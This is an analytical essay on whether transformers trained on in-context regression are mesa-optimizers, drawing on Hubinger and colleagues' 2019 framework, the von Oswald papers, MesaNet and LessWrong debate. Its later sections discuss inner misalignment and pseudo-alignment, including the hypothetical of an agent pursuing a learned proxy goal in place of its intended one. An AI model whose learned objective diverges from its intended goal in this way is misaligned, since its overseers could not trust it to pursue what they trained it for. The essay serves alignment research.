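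Showing that a transformer's predictions equal an optimizer's requires comparing individual predictions, preferably on unfamiliar data too. Zheng and colleagues describe mesa-optimization in roughly this sense, as a forward pass "equivalent to optimizing an inner objective function in-context". Matching predictions is a weak requirement. The networks trained on a single shared $W$ don't need to fit anything in context, yet they nearly meet it in long contexts because least squares also converges to $W$ as the context grows.

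The claim that a transformer runs a particular algorithm requires evidence about intermediate results, ideally from interventions whose effects match those expected from the algorithm. A single layer can't provide much of this evidence. One gradient step from zero is a weighted sum of targets, and calling it "one step of an optimizer" adds little if no further steps follow.

The 2019 definition is the most demanding. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system's algorithm uses, from the behavioral objective, which an observer could infer from behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, so having one does not make a system an optimizer.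 To call a transformer a mesa-optimizer in this sense, one would have to find an objective inside it and show that its computation uses that objective.

### The case for the term

If the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues run a learning algorithm, base optimization produced it. The objective is also easy to identify, since each context determines a loss $L_t$ that an experimenter can write down, and the minimum changes with the context. Probe performance improves from layer to layer, as expected if the layers make progress in minimizing $L_t$. False pairs in regression prompts cause the kind of error that minimizing $L_t$ would cause, even though the error hurts performance on the user's task.

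The 2019 paper also counts ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers, because they search a space of parameters for ones that do better on an objective. If gradient descent on a transformer's weights is optimization, then gradient descent on a linear model inside the transformer seems to be optimization too. The paper defines a mesa-optimizer as a network that implements some optimization process, so the network doesn't need to contain a separate agent.

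Alignment researchers discussed this question on the forum LessWrong when the earlier paper on regression prompts came out. The post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes the researcher davidad, who called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The post's author grouped the paper with work on networks that learn their own reinforcement learning procedures, and thought the more interesting finding was that something like gradient descent implements the inner learning.

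The 2019 paper does not count a case as mesa-optimization if the training task is itself optimization, which it calls meta-optimization. A mesa-optimizer must arise because optimizing helps with some other task. Training on regression prompts comes close to the excluded case. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* (Blaine) and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) both object that language models acquire in-context learning without explicit training for it.

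Autoregressive training partly addresses this objection because the loss is plain next-element prediction. But each sequence has a new $W$, so the task is still effectively a learning problem. Text may contain such problems too, but it was not designed so that every document would be one.

### An update rule or an objective

The commenter nostalgebraist rejected davidad's reading because the 2019 definition requires an objective that the system represents explicitly. On this view, a program that can differentiate any function it receives is fundamentally different from one that computes a single fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. The regression transformers are the second kind, like the descent program above, so one could not switch them from squared error to absolute error. Calling them optimizers is therefore "vacuous", nostalgebraist wrote, because any program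 maximizes some function that one can make up afterwards. But nostalgebraist did accept that the transformers implement gradient descent on squared error, as long as that phrase names one fixed procedure.

One reply is that this standard would exclude some ordinary training programs. Suppose a programmer works out the derivative of the squared error by hand and writes it into the code. The program then gives a linear model the same sequence of weights as a general library would, and neither program has to compute the loss to take its steps. It would be odd to call only the library's run optimization.

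Part of the objective does change, because it depends on the pairs in the context. In the regression experiments of Vladymyrov and colleagues, trained networks also adjusted their shrinkage to the noise in each prompt, which is much like changing the penalty term. The general form of the loss stays fixed.

The post's author found the retargeting criterion sensible but hard to apply. It was unclear, for example, whether a transformer would count if some prompts made it descend the squared error and others the absolute error, or if prompts had no such effect but changing one parameter inside the network did. The author suspected that there may be no clear cutoff. One could test for retargeting by training on some sequences with Gaussian noise, where squared error is a good loss, and others with occasional extreme outliers, where it isn't, and then looking for an activation that switches the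 network from one loss to the other. Finding one would be much better evidence of a represented objective than anything in the existing experiments. Until then, nostalgebraist's objection holds against the claim that these networks strictly meet the 2019 definition, but not against the claim that they run an optimization algorithm.

### Whether a few matrix products are a search

A seven-layer transformer performs the same operations in the same order on every sequence. It doesn't list candidates, compare their scores or check whether to stop. One might therefore say it evaluates a formula rather than searching.

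Ordinary training runs also often stop after a preset number of steps, so a fixed number of steps is not a good reason to deny that this is mesa-optimization. A least-squares loss has no local minima other than the global one, so following the slope can reach it without trying alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how much depends on search. They treat search as a sign that a system will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

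A harder question is what the layers search for. In Proposition 2, the preconditioning layers revise a vector $x$ until $A_tx=s_t$. This is gradient descent on

$$\tfrac12x^\top A_tx-s_t^\top x ,$$

which contains no targets and no prediction errors. In the rotation example, its value falls from $-0.75$ to $-0.9375$ and $-0.984$ over the first two layers, on its way to $-1$. If $W$ changes sign, the correct prediction reverses, but this objective stays exactly the same. The targets come in only at the final step. With a constant step size and a start at zero, the predictions are nevertheless the same as those of gradient descent on the regularized in-context objective. So one computation fits two different objectives, and even complete knowledge of the weights would not settle which of them is "the" mesa-objective.

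In the variant that takes one gradient step per layer, the intermediate predictions follow gradient descent on the in-context objective. The probe results for the six-layer linear network look more like that variant. But in 2023, von Oswald and colleagues reported a seven-layer softmax transformer without MLPs in which the preconditioned input improved gradually, and then the next observation became much easier to decode at the last layer. This is closer to Proposition 2. Different networks may distribute the computation across layers differently, so it is risky to speak of a single algorithm that training finds.

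### Redescribing any good estimator

Any function can be described as minimizing something. If a network outputs $f(s)$, its output is the $p$ that minimizes $\|p-f(s)\|^2$, but this description is as uninformative as the bottle cap's behavioral objective. Ridge regression can also be described in Bayesian terms. Calling the network an optimizer may therefore reflect the observer's taste more than the network itself.

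Blaine's post describes a clear case of empty redescription. Dai and colleagues rearranged the formula for linear attention so that part of it resembles a gradient update, and called that part a "meta-gradient". The rearrangement works for any attention layer, whatever its weights. They also compared in-context learning in GPT models with one step of fine-tuning, but by Blaine's account several of the similarities they list follow from how they set up the comparison. The attention patterns of the two methods had a cosine similarity of at most 0.687, whereas identical linear models would have a similarity of 1.

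The least-squares account is stronger because tests could have shown it to be false. Blaine finds even the match between one trained linear layer and a gradient step less surprising than it looks, because linear models form a small class and one gradient step is itself linear. This somewhat understates the result, because although the prediction is linear in the query, the layer has to compute the right matrix from each new context, and other weights would have produced other matrices. Blaine's doubts are more convincing for deeper and nonlinear networks, where the match required GD++ and its extra parameters.

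The Bayesian and optimization descriptions can both be true of the same network. The Bayesian description specifies which answer is best given some assumptions, and an optimization algorithm is one way to compute that answer. The Bayesian description does show that the objective need not be anything like a goal, since few people would say that computing a posterior mean involves wanting something.

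### How the authors' claims changed

Johannes von Oswald agreed in a LessWrong discussion of the regression paper that the paper explained the mechanism only for transformers made of self-attention layers. He wrote that he tried to limit the claim to the simple problems in the paper, and that he was working on language experiments.

Von Oswald and colleagues were much bolder in the abstract of the 2023 successor, where they hypothesized that "the strong performance of Transformers stems from an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". That is a claim about why transformers work in general, and experiments on linear dynamical systems can't support it. They were more careful in the discussion section, where they said that solving least-squares problems was unlikely to be a universal explanation of trained transformers.

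Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They always used softmax attention in the first layer and varied the later layers. Models with mesa-layers beat those with linear attention, roughly matched pure softmax models at two layers, and came close to them at four. The researchers acknowledged that these results did not establish mesa-optimization in standard transformers, but thought they suggested it might occur there. This inference is weak, because a built-in least-squares solver could help with text whether or not softmax transformers learn one.

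The bold abstract was still in place when von Oswald and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. The abstract of the October 2024 revision doesn't mention the strong performance of transformers or use the word "mesa-optimization", which remains in the title. It says that next-token training on synthetic sequences produces "a subsidiary learning algorithm" whose operation "corresponds to" gradient-based optimization of a principled objective. These statements stay close to the experiments. The closing sentence goes further and says that the findings explain in-context learning as a product of autoregressive training, without limiting this to the models in the study.

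In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues make a different and narrower claim. They say their layer is related to mesa-optimization because training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves".

MesaNet is therefore a weaker case of mesa-optimization than a transformer that learned to solve least squares would be. A mesa-layer solves regression problems with any weights, including the random ones it has before training, so finding an optimizer in a trained MesaNet isn't evidence of whether training tends to produce optimizers. Similarly, the designers of TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent, built in its search through a tree of possible futures. Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer by design and mention it only to illustrate what a network might one day learn by itself.

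MesaNet is still relevant to which objectives training selects. In a trained language model, von Oswald and colleagues found that roughly one or two heads per layer had regression problems with a large condition number that grew with the sequence, while the other heads had low and fairly constant ones. These measurements concern only the keys and penalties, not the targets, but they show that the heads do not all solve the same problem. The keys and values in such a layer define its objective, so researchers don't have to search for it, but it is much less clear what a given head's regression contributes to predicting text.

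### Conflict between the objectives

The 2019 paper divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and what people want, and inner alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and the mesa-objective. In the least-squares account, the in-context objective is the training loss of a linear model on the pairs already in the context, so it has little room to differ from the training objective.

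The false pairs might seem to show one, but they mostly don't. In a long regression prompt with ten-dimensional vectors, a predictor has these expected squared errors for each $y_i$ and each following $x_{i+1}$:

| Prediction rule | Error on $y_i$ | Error on $x_{i+1}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply $W$ everywhere | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Apply $W/2$ everywhere | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Apply $W$ to $x_i$, predict zero after $y_i$ | 0 | 10 | 10 |

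The user cares only about the error on $y_i$, and $W$ is perfect by that measure. Least squares gives $W/2$ because it minimizes the sum of both errors. The training objective, next-element prediction, also counts both errors, so $W/2$ scores better than $W$ on it too. The conflict is therefore between the user's goal and the training objective, which makes it closer to an outer alignment problem. The last rule in the table scores better still on the training objective, but a solver that fits one linear map to all pairs cannot find it because no single linear map can express it.

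A change of task within one context is closer to an inner gap. During training, $W$ never changes within a sequence, so a map that fits the past pairs also predicts the next element well. After a switch from $W_1$ to $W_2$, a solver that fits the whole context predicts the next element worse because it also keeps its error on the old pairs low. Hubinger and colleagues use the term pseudo-alignment for objectives that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and later heads for red objects that are not doors. If the trained transformers do weight old and new pairs equally, the least-squares case has the same structure, but the only consequence is a bad prediction.

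### What follows for worries about inner goals

The 2019 paper warns mainly about objectives and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world. A least-squares fit has a much narrower objective. It covers only pairs already in the context, so it does not reward influencing what comes next. If a network with an exact solver generates a sequence by reading its own predictions back in, each new pair fits the current linear model perfectly. The added error term is zero for that model and cannot be negative for any other, so the solver never changes its model and has no incentive to steer the sequence. The fit is also lost when the context ends, leaving only the trained weights that define the fitting procedure.

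Commenters on LessWrong made much the same distinction. One argued that most of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that evaluate real-world consequences, and that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize. Another accepted that the transformers only optimize how well an internal model fits the data, but thought the result was relevant to the narrower question of whether training would ever favour an internal optimization algorithm. Some people doubt that it would, because such an algorithm might be too inefficient or too hard to find. A learned least-squares solver would be a counterexample to the general form of that doubt, but it would leave open whether training favours optimizers with aims about the world.

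The counterexample may also be an unusually easy case. Another commenter pointed out that self-attention is already close to a gradient step, so training has little left to learn, and other optimization algorithms could still be very hard to find. Vladymyrov and colleagues support this caution with a theorem showing that a linear transformer maintains a linear model of its context even with random weights. The attention formula is not similarly close to a planning algorithm.

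In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues declined to comment on the risks of mesa-optimization and offered their networks to safety researchers as a toy model. Researchers can use the networks to test methods for finding objectives, because they know the data-generating process and can compute the supposed objective for every context. So far, they can read the loss from the weights of a one-layer network but not from those of the six-layer one.
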